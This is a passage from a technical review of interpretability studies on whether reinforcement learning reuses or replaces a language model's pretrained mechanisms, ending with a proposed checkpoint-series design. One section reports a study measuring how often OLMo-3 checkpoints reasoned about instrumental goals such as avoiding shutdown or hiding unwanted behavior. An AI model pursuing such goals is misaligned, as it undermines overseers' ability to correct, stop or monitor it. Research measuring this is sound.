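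RL can also add a connection while changing each weight very little. Suppose it connects the doubt feature to the direction that leads the model to write "Wait". If *v* is the direction of the doubt feature and *u* the direction that leads to "Wait", both of length 1, then adding the matrix *u v*ᵀ to the weights creates the connection at full strength. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this changes a typical entry by about 1/4,096, or 0.00024. That is around 1% of a weight of 0.02, and RL could make the change in about 80 steps in the same direction. A plot of the weights would look almost the same as before, even though the model would now backtrack when the doubt feature is active.

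Merging experiments give some indirect evidence that small updates matter. Wu and colleagues merged pairs of 7-billion-parameter models by averaging their weights and by other standard methods. On grade-school mathematics, merging two RL models brought accuracy below the pair's average, whereas merging two SFT models brought it above. The RL models' updates were nearly at right angles to each other, as almost any two unrelated vectors with millions of components are, so the angle does not establish Wu and colleagues' interpretation that different runs find different shortcuts. The drop in accuracy still suggests that sparse RL updates make changes the model depends on.

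Widespread weight changes also don't prove that a mechanism changed. To test their theory, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a network's weight matrices without changing what the network computes. Such a rotation can change almost every weight in a matrix.

### Which features are new?

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models, so that researchers can see which features the models share. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. To compare a base model with its RL-trained version, one proceeds as follows:

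1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at the same layer, h_base and h_RL.
2. Compute a single list of feature strengths from both: f = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_RL h_RL + b). The matrices E and the constants b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Reconstruct each model's activations from this list. Feature *i* has one direction in the base model, d_base, and another in the RL model, d_RL. Each reconstruction, written ĥ, is the sum of that model's directions multiplied by the feature strengths, plus a constant.
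4. Adjust the matrices, constants and directions to minimize the loss

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_RL − ĥ_RL‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_RL‖)

The first two terms penalize errors in the reconstruction. The third penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. After training, the lengths of a feature's two directions indicate how much each model uses it. The relative decoder norm turns them into one number:

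Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d_RL‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_RL‖, ‖d_base‖)]

If a feature's directions in the base model and the RL model both have length 1, Δ is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If the base model's direction has length 0, Δ is 1 and the feature seems to be new. If the lengths are 0.2 in the base model and 1 in the RL model, Δ is 0.9, which is roughly where researchers start to call a feature new.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the others were shared. Most shared features pointed in the same direction in both models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or even opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

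Many features that look new after RL already existed in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two kinds of false positive. The first, complete shrinkage, happens because the crosscoder's loss penalizes the length of feature vectors, with weight λ. If a feature contributes a vector of length *c* to a model's activations, the loss is lowest when the crosscoder assigns it length *c* − λ/2, or zero when *c* is below λ/2. Suppose λ = 1 and the feature contributes 0.45 in the base model and 1 in the RL model. The crosscoder then assigns it lengths of 0 and 0.5, so Δ = 1, as if RL had created the feature. The true lengths would give Δ = 0.78, because RL only roughly doubled the feature's strength.

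In the second kind, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models. A shared feature adds fᵢ(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_RL‖) to the sparsity penalty. Two exclusive features with the same directions and strengths add the same total, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in the same direction.

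To catch these errors, Minder and colleagues took the direction of each supposedly new feature and calculated the multiple of it, β, that best fitted each model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_RL should be close to 0 if the feature is really new and close to 1 if both models have it equally. They also ran the test separately on the reconstruction and its error to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 features the standard crosscoder marked as new failed the test. A variant called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts instead of penalizing length, did much better. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in models fine-tuned with RL.

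They then tested whether the BatchTopK features had causal effects by adding the supposedly new ones to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of these features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Over whole responses, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder didn't reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it did, so finding few new features with a crosscoder doesn't establish that RL added little.

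Crosscoders may even be biased towards finding reuse. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces errors in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When a crosscoder has too few features to represent everything, as is normal, training favours shared features, and the remaining exclusive ones have to cover more. In a comparison of small Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Designating some features as shared and lowering their penalty made most of the exclusive features interpretable.

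A harder problem is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates at different times. In synthetic data, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that crosscoders classified features common to both models as exclusive to one if the models rarely activated them on the same inputs. If RL taught a model to activate its doubt feature after every subtotal, the crosscoder might list that feature as new. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are most useful when fine-tuning takes a larger share of compute, as it would at high ρ, but they did not test this.

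### Can the base model reproduce the behavior?

The recovery fraction is the share of RL's gain that the base model's own mechanisms can reproduce. To measure it, Venhoff and colleagues built hybrid models that activate those mechanisms in the base model. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in an RL model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model produce that kind of step. The base model then generated solutions while the RL model processed the same text. The hybrid kept the base model's next token if the RL model predicted the same one. Otherwise, it used the RL model's activations to select a category and added the matching vector to the base model's activations, which happened for roughly 5 to 12% of tokens.

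For a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 61.1% for the base model, 81.8% for the hybrid and 95.8% for the RL model. The hybrid thus gained 20.7 of the 34.7 points between the base and RL models, a recovery fraction of 0.60. The average over four model sizes and three sets of problems was about 0.76, but the individual values vary a lot:

| Size of model | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MATH500 | Other competition problems |
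|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 7 billion | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 32 billion | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

On the harder problems, the hybrids recovered nearly all of the gain in the smallest model but only about half of it in the two largest. The small models had less to recover, since RL had raised the smallest one's score on these problems by under ten points. The hybrids may also have benefited a little from always choosing the most likely token, while the RL models sampled. I would therefore put more weight on the values near 0.5. The shortfall there could come from new mechanisms or from imperfect steering.

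The fraction recovered dropped sharply, to between 0.20 and 0.28, when the categories were chosen at random, and it was negative with random vectors. So the vectors do something specific, but it is less clear that they represent the base model's mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues trained them to make the base model predict the RL model's next token at places where the two models disagreed. This training finds whatever direction best makes the base model imitate the RL model, and that direction may include some of what RL taught. Venhoff and colleagues also deliberately let the RL model determine where to steer and in which category, because they think RL mainly teaches a model when to use its mechanisms. But this means the hybrid can't show how the base model would perform on its own.

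There are two reasons to doubt this objection. First, a handful of vectors, used on a small share of tokens, can't hold the answers to hundreds of problems. Second, the same procedure recovered only about 11% of the gain for models distilled from R1, so training the vectors on a stronger model's outputs doesn't guarantee a high score. However, RL models write text that is closer to their base models' text than distilled models do, and this could make RL models easier to imitate even if their mechanisms differ from the base models'.

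In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze all the original model's weights and used RL, rather than imitation, to train only vectors added to its activations. They report that training one vector per layer can match full fine-tuning. This is good evidence for reuse, because the original network could already perform every computation that follows the added vectors.

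But a recovered gain can have a simple source. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed over half the gap to full training, mainly by making the model start its answer with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt instead, the unmodified model improved by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Presumably the word leads into a worked solution ("To solve this..."). The base model's ability to write such solutions is a pretrained mechanism, so this is still reuse, but the vector itself is not a reasoning mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect was similar but weaker.

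One can test persistence more directly by training these vectors on a base model and then inserting them into a later version. Vectors trained on base Llama-3.1-8B had 74% as much effect in the instruction-tuned model as vectors trained on that model itself, and for Qwen2.5-7B the figure was 55%. Nobody seems to have repeated this test across a long RL run.

Ward and colleagues relied less on optimization to find their backtracking direction. They averaged the base model's activations, although on text that the distilled reasoning model wrote. The direction had no significant positive effect on the output scores for words like "Wait", so it did not simply make those words more likely. It also increased backtracking much more than control vectors did, including random noise, though noise had some effect.

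The direction was present in the base model but induced backtracking only in the reasoning model, so a recovery test in the base model would have scored it at zero. A high recovery fraction supports reuse, but a low one may only mean that training rewired old features. The best complement to a recovery test is to ablate the old feature in the RL model, as Du and colleagues did, to test whether the trained network still depends on it.

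### How much do reruns differ?

The studies so far mostly compare one base model with one trained model, without repeating the training to show how much of the difference could be due to chance. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated training runs can differ.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions, repeating each kind of training with several seeds. They then ran 500 passages of general text through each model and used sparse autoencoders, trained on the base model, to find which features at layer 14 tended to be active together with which features at layer 22. Each such pair is an edge in a graph, and they kept the 10,000 strongest edges. The distance between two models is

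D = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in either graph)

After 29 steps of SFT, the models were 0.057 to 0.061 away from the base model, while reruns with different seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 away from each other. SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 edges, and changing only the seed replaced about 185. SFT's effect was clearly larger than the variation between reruns. Chen and colleagues found the same with Llama-3.1-8B, where the distances were about 0.045 from the base and 0.022 to 0.026 between reruns.

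By contrast, five models trained with GRPO for 100 to 300 steps were 0.034 to 0.039 away from the base model and 0.035 to 0.039 away from each other. None was outside the band, although the training had improved accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks. The SFT runs moved the graph further, even though they trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.37% of the parameters, while GRPO could change every weight in the model. This is another reason not to judge internal change by counting weights.

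DPO fell in between, with no steady rise in change as training went on. With all graphs built on the same type of GPU, three of four DPO runs were outside the band at 12 steps, one at 29 and three at 60. In an early version of the analysis, the counts were zero, two and four, which suggested that more training caused more change. Chen and colleagues had built some of those graphs on a different type of GPU, which by itself shifts the distances by about as much as a new seed does. They withdrew the claim after the corrected counts no longer showed the trend.

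They also checked a supposed signature of RL. In the GRPO models, a few features dominated the graph. Someone who looked only at the trained models might conclude that RL had concentrated their activity. But the base model, which had received no RL, was just as concentrated, with 1% of the active layer-22 features accounting for 42.7% of the edge weight. The remedy is a matched-base control. For any statistic T, one credits training only with

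ΔT = T(trained model) − T(base model)

and measures both with the same tools and texts.

How many reruns are enough? Suppose training changes the graph no more than a new seed does, so that the base model is in effect one more rerun. Together with *k* actual reruns, there are *k* + 1 models, and any of them could by chance be the odd one out, further from all the others than they are from each other. At most one model can be in that position, and each is equally likely to be, so the probability that it is the base model is

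p ≤ 1/(*k* + 1)

With *k* = 4, the bound is 1/5, or 0.20, so this argument can't rule out chance at the usual 0.05 level even if all four reruns are far from the base model. A bound of 0.05 takes *k* = 19. Neither a larger effect nor the number of pairs among the reruns (6 for four reruns and 171 for nineteen) changes the bound. In the main SFT experiment, the average distance from the base model was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but four reruns still gave only p ≤ 0.20. Chen and colleagues later did 20 reruns, all of which fell outside the band, giving p ≤ 1/21.

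The bound treats the base model as another rerun, which is not quite right because every run starts from it. A very large effect that appears in two model families is convincing even without a small p-value. Comparing two kinds of training requires fewer runs. After 29 steps, the distances from the base model for four SFT runs did not overlap with those for four DPO runs. If the two kinds of training had the same effect, the probability of this would be at most 2 × 4! × 4!/8!, or 1/35.

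By this standard, steering experiments provide only thin evidence for reuse. Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each model and kept the best, but they had only one RL-trained model of each size. We don't know how much the recovery fraction would vary if someone repeated the RL.

Even a distance outside the band doesn't prove that a mechanism changed. Chen and colleagues found that disrupting the features behind the edges that SFT had added affected the model's output, on average, 12 times as much as disrupting random features. But at two of the three graph sizes, these features were less important in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to features specific to the base graph. The test at the third size failed a quality check. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that the pattern of activity changed.

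### Why a null result is not evidence of persistence

It would be tempting to read the GRPO result as showing that light RL leaves mechanisms intact. The measurement was reasonably sensitive, since it could have picked up a shift about a tenth as large as SFT's. However, the rerun band can hide a change that all the runs share. Suppose each run moves the model by the same shared change of length *c* and by a random change of length σ, with all these changes at right angles. Then

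distance from the base to a run = √(*c*² + σ²)

distance between two runs = √(2σ²)

The base model stands out only if the shared change, *c*, is larger than the random one, σ. If the two were equal, the shared change would go unnoticed. If there were no shared change, the runs should be closer to the base model than to each other. The GRPO runs were about as far from the base model as from each other, so there may be a real shared change. Graphs of features don't behave exactly like points in space, so this is a reason for caution, not an estimate of *c*.

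The test could also have missed a change because Chen and colleagues ran it on general text, whereas RL had trained the model to call functions. They also tried to measure the graph on function-calling tasks, but there the method failed to detect even the effect of SFT. As they point out, 300 steps on a 1.7-billion-parameter model are also little evidence about long RL runs.

A null result counts as evidence of persistence only if researchers show that the change is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and Chen and colleagues did not run one. Suppose the limit is a drop of 0.10 in the recovery fraction. If the measured drop is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.07, the result supports persistence. If the interval instead runs from −0.10 to 0.14, the result is inconclusive because the true drop could be larger than the limit.

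## What have comparisons of successive RL checkpoints found?

Most studies compare a model before and after training. A series of checkpoints also shows the order of the changes, which Barez and colleagues point out can help researchers choose between competing explanations. Suppose ablating the doubt feature stops affecting backtracking around step 500. A new feature that began to control backtracking at step 480 might have replaced it, but one that appeared at step 2,000 could not have.

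In the checkpoint series published so far, RL mostly strengthens or weakens features that the model already had, and many of the internal changes come early. One study instead reports constant turnover and another reports entirely new features, but their methods can't establish either finding. All the runs are far shorter than frontier runs.

### Do RL's features keep changing?

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, each once with GRPO and once with SFT. At 128 problems per step, one pass through the data takes about 370 steps. They saved five checkpoints from each run and trained a separate crosscoder to compare each checkpoint with its base model.

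SFT produced many features nearly exclusive to the trained model, while RL produced few. A single crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together gave the same result. But the difference may come from the training text rather than the training method, because the SFT models imitated solutions from the much larger Qwen3-32B, whereas the RL models learned from their own attempts. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT added no features when the example solutions came from an RL-trained model with 4 billion parameters.

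At each checkpoint, Shi and colleagues listed the 50 features most exclusive to the trained model. The SFT lists overlapped heavily, but RL lists from neighboring checkpoints had almost nothing in common until near the end of training. They take this as a sign that RL keeps reorganizing the model's features.

This conclusion depends on matching features across crosscoders. Each crosscoder learns its own features, so feature 2026 in one need not correspond to feature 2026 in another. Shi and colleagues make this point when they compare SFT with RL, but they don't explain how they matched features across checkpoints. If the numbering were arbitrary, two lists of 50 out of, say, 16,000 features would share 0.16 features on average, which would look like constant turnover. The overlap between the SFT lists suggests that the numbering partly carried over, perhaps because the crosscoders started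 from the same random values.

Even with perfect matching, noise in the fit could change the RL lists. Few RL features stand out, so the ranking depends on small differences. If one feature has a relative norm of 0.60 and another 0.59, an error of 0.02 is enough to swap them. Training two crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint would show how much of the turnover comes from this noise.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind RL's gains outside mathematics. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and kept the features that were consistently more active in the RL model across five tasks. Setting these features to zero made the RL models miss 14 to 46% of the questions. Forcing them to a high value made the base models answer 13 to 56% correctly.

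Shi and colleagues report no control with random features. Their experiment needs one because they used only questions that the RL model had answered correctly and the base model had answered incorrectly. Any disruption can therefore only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. If the base model switches at random from a wrong answer on a four-option question, it will be right a third of the time. PIQA, one of two tests they held back as a check, has only two options per question, so any change of answer by the base model is a correction. The gains of 28 and 33 points on PIQA may show only that the intervention changed that share of the base model's answers.

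### Did RL build features from scratch?

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim, from a shorter run, that RL seems to have built some behaviors from scratch. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 58 steps and examined 29 checkpoints, from step 2 to step 58. It fitted one sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features to the step 58 model only, then applied it unchanged to all the checkpoints. Thirteen features had scores that started near zero and rose steadily. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is" before a boxed result, and another to "we can write" before a new equation. The paper concludes that the low early scores rule out a mere reweighting of existing circuits.

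The score doesn't measure whether a feature is active. For each feature it is

score = (share of activation on reasoning words) × *H*^α − (share of activation on other words)

where *H* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the feature responds to many kinds of reasoning words. The shares are relative to all the features together. A feature that supplies 0.1% of the total on reasoning words and 0.1% elsewhere scores zero when *H* is 1, even though it is active throughout. If its share on reasoning words later rises to 0.15%, it seems to emerge. It could even do so without becoming more active, if other features weakened.

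The series also leaves out the base model, so it can't show that the features were absent before training. They may have been present already, because the base model solved 65% of MATH-500 problems and so must often have ended its solutions with an answer the grader could extract. If the researchers measured each checkpoint on its own solutions, a feature for "The final answer is" would also become more active simply because the model wrote the phrase more often.

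A dictionary fitted to one model can miss a feature in another even when both have it. Suppose the base model represents "state the answer now" along a direction 60 degrees away from the one used at step 58. A dictionary fitted at step 58 would pick up only half of the feature's strength in the base model (cos 60° = 0.5). Because the autoencoder keeps only the strongest features for each token, it may record zero. The feature would then look new even if RL had only gradually rotated its direction. Few directions probably rotate that far in 58 steps, but this could become a serious problem over a parity run.

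A dictionary fitted to particular activations measures how strongly activations on the chosen text lie along its directions, so it can't show that a feature was absent from the base model. To support a claim of absence, researchers would have to run the base model on the same text, fit a new dictionary to its activations and find no close match for the feature. They would also have to show that adding the feature's direction to the base model doesn't produce the behavior, although even that isn't conclusive, as the backtracking direction showed.

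The sample-difficulty study also gives a reason not to measure new ability by counting new features. Training on the hardest problems produced 35 features that did not emerge at other difficulty levels, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Yet training on the hardest problems raised the model's average score on five benchmarks only from 30.9 to 31.9, while training on medium ones raised it to 38.1.

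Du and colleagues avoided the main problem by fitting one autoencoder to activations pooled from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints. Across 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only about ten features changed much, and they changed smoothly. The features that strengthened respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps, much like several of the thirteen features above. Du and colleagues interpret this as RL amplifying what the model already had. This doesn't refute the claim that new features appeared, because the two studies used different starting models, but it shows how much the interpretation depends on the dictionary and the baseline.

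Adding the strengthened directions to the starting model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% under a strict grader, which also required a particular wrapper around the answer. The RL model reached 17.5%. Random directions had no comparable effect. But accuracy changed only modestly under a lenient grader that ignored the wrapper, so most of the recovered gain came from better formatting. Du and colleagues also steered the model close to its output, where a direction can make certain tokens more likely without causing much further computation.

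Their dictionary may also miss some features. They built it from activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, so it may lack features that matter only in the middle of a solution. A feature that existed only at the last checkpoint would appear in a small share of the pooled data, so the autoencoder might not give it its own direction.

Du and colleagues' most useful finding for a longer series is that the formatting features had mostly settled before the model got better at reasoning. About 86% of the strengthening took place in the first 50 steps. When they restarted the run from an apparent plateau and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Something other than the formatting features probably caused this later improvement.

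The same study examined 29 grade-school problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, was counted as solving only after RL. Before RL, the model solved 23.5% of them on average with one sample per problem, and all 29 with 64 samples per problem. This supports the idea that the model reuses pretrained mechanisms for easy problems after short RL.

### Do circuits survive?

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tracked attention heads instead of features. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, using either RL or SFT, and searched for the circuit of heads responsible for its answers after each of two epochs, or passes through the data. With RL, the new circuit contained 69.8% of the original circuit's heads after the first epoch and 72.5% after the second. With SFT, it contained 63.5% and then 59.0%.

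These percentages look high partly because the circuits are large. The original circuit contains 297 of the model's 576 heads (51.6%). In the paper's final comparison, the RL circuit has about 296 heads and the SFT circuit about 265. Random sets of those sizes would contain about 51% and 46% of the original heads. The RL circuit contained 68% and the SFT circuit 52%, which are 17 and 6 percentage points above chance. RL still retained more of the original heads than SFT, but these figures don't show that two-thirds or half of a mechanism survived.

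Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL restored parts of the circuit between the two epochs. The increase from 69.8% to 72.5% is eight heads, and they didn't report how much the result varies when the search is repeated on one model. Their methods section describes the RL model as a continuation of the SFT model. If so, the two series aren't independent, and RL may have restored heads that SFT had disrupted.

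The retained heads' causal influence on the RL model's answers fell from 15.8 to 10.6 between the epochs, even though the number of retained heads rose. Their influence also fell under SFT, from 10.4 to 6.3. Two points can't establish a trend, but a series of checkpoints should measure the heads' causal influence as well as their presence, because the two can move in opposite directions.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) estimated the importance of connections in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, comparing each model before and after fine-tuning. In the three pairs trained with online RL, connections were generally stronger afterwards and importance was spread over more of them. For one pair on competition problems, average strength rose by about 7%. Without intermediate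 checkpoints, we can't tell whether this was a smooth increase, an early jump or a peak followed by a decline, and each would support a different account of what RL does. The study also used only problems that both models in a pair had solved, which leaves out the ones RL had taught the model to solve.

### What two endpoints would have hidden

The longest series is in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), which measured the behavior of 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Each checkpoint received the same 76 prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether the responses contained reasoning about instrumental goals. These are goals, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior, that help an agent pursue almost any other goal.

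The rate of instrumental responses was 25.0% after SFT and 38.2% after DPO. It peaked at 46.1% at RL step 200, then fell to 22.4% at step 800 and 11.8% in the final model. The apparent effect of training therefore depends on which two checkpoints one compares:

| Checkpoints | Change in rate (points) | What one might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL step 200 | +21.1 | Further training nearly doubles instrumental responses |
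| SFT and RL step 800 | −2.6 | Further training has little effect |
| SFT and final model | −13.2 | Further training halves them |
| DPO and RL step 350 | −1.3 | RL has little effect |
| DPO and final model | −26.3 | RL removes more than two-thirds of them |

Between SFT and step 800, the judgment changed on 22 of the 76 prompts, although the total number of instrumental responses changed little. Ten prompts drew an instrumental response only at step 800, and twelve did so only at the SFT checkpoint.

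The late fall is better supported than the early rise. Most of the rise happened during DPO, before RL began. From step 50 to step 175, the rate stayed between 34% and 41%, close to its level after DPO. The peak at step 200 is a single checkpoint with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 58%, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of that checkpoint's responses. A simpler description of the data is a jump during DPO, a plateau until about step 450 and then a long decline.

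Part of the decline may be an artifact, because Alparslan and colleagues cut off responses at 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, more of their responses may have ended before reaching a plan. The drop could also come from a change in how the model interprets the prompts or in what it will write. Alparslan and colleagues note that the model could keep the underlying representations and express them less often. Their series can't separate these possibilities, but it does narrow the search for internal changes to the period between step 450 and the end of training. The larger OLMo-3-32B-Think also had a lower rate after RL (22.4%, compared with 35.5% after SFT), but with only two checkpoints we can't tell whether it followed the same path.

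### Where the studies agree, and how little RL they cover

The studies agree most closely that new features are rare. In one comparison, Yu and colleagues examined a starting model and a version of it that had received further RL and then served as its teacher. They found no feature that belonged mainly to the RL-trained version, but the shared features were active at different rates. RL had changed how the model expressed doubt, with the feature for "Wait" active 34% less often than in the starting model and the one for "maybe" and "perhaps" active 52% more often.

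Most of this evidence comes from the middle of the network, however. Shi et al. and Yu et al. both fitted their crosscoders to a middle layer, but Du et al. found much larger changes near the output. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Shi et al. and Yu et al. may therefore have studied layers that RL changes relatively little.

Studies also partly agree that internal changes begin quickly. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) tracked a vision-language model across 11 RL checkpoints. Probes for the state of a game became more accurate in the deep layers, mostly within the first three checkpoints, but the model's attention to the image rose steadily throughout the run. Like the late gain in reasoning that Du and colleagues observed, this suggests that changes happen on different timescales, so a plateau in one measurement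 doesn't mean that RL has stopped changing the model.

The findings appear to conflict mostly because the studies measured change differently. Shi and colleagues report constant turnover, while Du and colleagues report a smooth change in a few features, but only Du and colleagues used the same dictionary for all the checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues found that RL engages more connections. This is compatible with a change in only ten features, because one stronger feature can send a signal through many connections.

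None of these series tells us much about frontier training, because they contain so little RL. Shi and colleagues' run generated 376,000 attempts of at most 16,000 tokens, or up to 6 billion tokens. Qwen3's pretraining used about 36 trillion. With 8 operations per parameter for each RL token and 6 for each pretraining token,

ρ ≤ (8 × 6 × 10⁹) / (6 × 36 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.0002

| Study | Model | RL steps | RL checkpoints | Approximate ρ |
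|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-difficulty study | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58 | 29 | At most 0.00001 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 370 | 5 | At most 0.0002 |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 600, then 2,000 more | 13 in the first run | 0.0002, assuming 1,024 attempts of 1,000 tokens per step |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Two epochs | 2 | Unknown |
| Alparslan and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B-Think | More than 1,375 | 14 | 0.003, assuming 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens per step |

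R1's estimated ratio of 0.2 is about 70 times the highest value in this table and at least 15,000 times the lowest. The gap is smaller when measured by how far the weights could move. Shi and colleagues made about 730 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so no weight could move by much more than 0.0007. The limit in the earlier example of a parity run was 0.09, about 125 times as high, whereas Shi and colleagues would have needed at least 4,500 times as much compute to reach parity. Small experiments may therefore be more informative about parity than their compute suggests, though the limit on their weight movement is still lower by a factor of 100 or more.

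Because the models had so little RL training, the results favor reuse only over an extreme version of takeover that hardly anyone holds, in which RL starts to replace mechanisms within a few hundred steps.

### A series that could tell the hypotheses apart

A decisive series of checkpoints has to extend past parity and use the same measurements throughout.

If each checkpoint has twice the RL compute of the one before, 16 checkpoints cover the range from ρ = 0.0001 to about 3.3. If the same number were spaced evenly, the first would be at 0.2, which is R1's level and higher than anything in the published series. Doubling leaves a wide gap at the end, since the last interval contains half the run. Researchers can save extra checkpoints there and analyze them if the neighboring ones differ by more than a limit fixed in advance.

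The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up. If it falls towards zero, the features will stop changing at the end of the run whatever ρ is. Such a schedule could have contributed to the plateau that Du and colleagues later trained past.

**A fixed dictionary and a refitted one.** Before RL begins, researchers would fit an autoencoder to the base model and freeze it. This dictionary tracks old features, and if its reconstructions get worse, the activations have moved outside what it can represent. At each checkpoint they would also fit a new dictionary, which can find features that the old one lacks. Neither is enough alone:

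| Frozen base dictionary | Refitted dictionary | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Still reconstructs well | Features match those of the base | The old features are present, but may have lost their role |
| Still reconstructs well | Some features match nothing in the base | RL has combined old features, or the fit is unreliable |
| Reconstructs badly | Features match the base at changed angles | The old features have drifted |
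| Reconstructs badly | Some features match nothing in the base | RL may have built new features |

Matching has to rely on the features' directions and on when they are active, not on their index numbers. It also needs a noise baseline, because if two dictionaries fitted to the same checkpoint with different seeds share 70% of their features, a 68% match between two checkpoints is not evidence of turnover. In a precedent from pretraining, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at once and repeated this with three seeds. Training used one GPU and about 400 million tokens, so this part of the design is feasible for small models.

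A method from Yu and colleagues could link the dictionaries. They fitted a crosscoder to a student model before and after distillation, together with its teacher. The student's activations differed by only 7 to 12% between the two versions, so training hardly determined how the crosscoder should tell them apart. If W₁ and W₂ are the encoder matrices for the two versions, only their sum is reliable, and the difference is mostly left over from the random starting values. Yu and colleagues therefore put the activations *h* of a single checkpoint into both places:

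W₁*h* + W₂*h* = (W₁ + W₂)*h*

The unreliable difference cancels, and the crosscoder can then analyze checkpoints it wasn't trained on. But it can describe them only in terms of features it has already learned, so it doesn't replace refitting.

All checkpoints should process the same text, including solutions from early, middle and late in the run. Otherwise, a feature may seem to grow only because later checkpoints write more of the text that activates it.

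**Causal tests at every checkpoint.** Researchers would choose the base model's mechanisms and the test problems before the run. At each checkpoint they would then:

1. Ablate the chosen base features, and separately ablate random features that are equally active.
2. Ablate any new features that the refitted dictionary has found.
3. Ablate old and new features together, because either set may act as a backup for the other.
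4. Measure the recovery fraction.

To test backtracking, researchers could insert the error 347 × 8 = 2,676 into some solutions and the correct product into others, then count how often the model goes back. Suppose ablating the doubt feature at ρ = 0.01 prevents two-thirds of the backtracking after errors. Under reuse, ablating it should still prevent two-thirds at ρ = 1. Under gradual takeover, it might prevent half at 0.1 and a tenth at 1. Under the threshold hypothesis, it could prevent two-thirds up to 0.4 and almost none at 0.8. The old mechanism still works as a backup if ablating the old feature alone has no effect but ablating both old and new does far more damage than ablating only the new one.

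The tests should cover all the chosen problems, including those the base model already solved, to avoid the selection effect in Shi and colleagues' interventions. They should also grade answers both with and without the required format. Otherwise, a high recovery fraction might mean only that the base model has learned where to put its answer.

The recovery fraction will be nearly useless at the first few checkpoints because it divides by RL's gain, which is still small. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the rebuilt model's score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. This alone gives the recovery fraction a standard error of about 0.06 if RL has added 40 points, but 0.56 if it has added only 4. Evidence from the early checkpoints therefore has to come mainly from the ablation tests.

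**Reruns paired with a control.** Any further training may change old mechanisms, so each RL run needs a control run that starts from the same base model and continues ordinary next-token training with the same compute. Suppose the chosen features have lost 12% of their causal effect by ρ = 1 in the RL run. If they have lost 10% in the control, RL explains little of the loss. If they have lost none in the control, RL is probably responsible.

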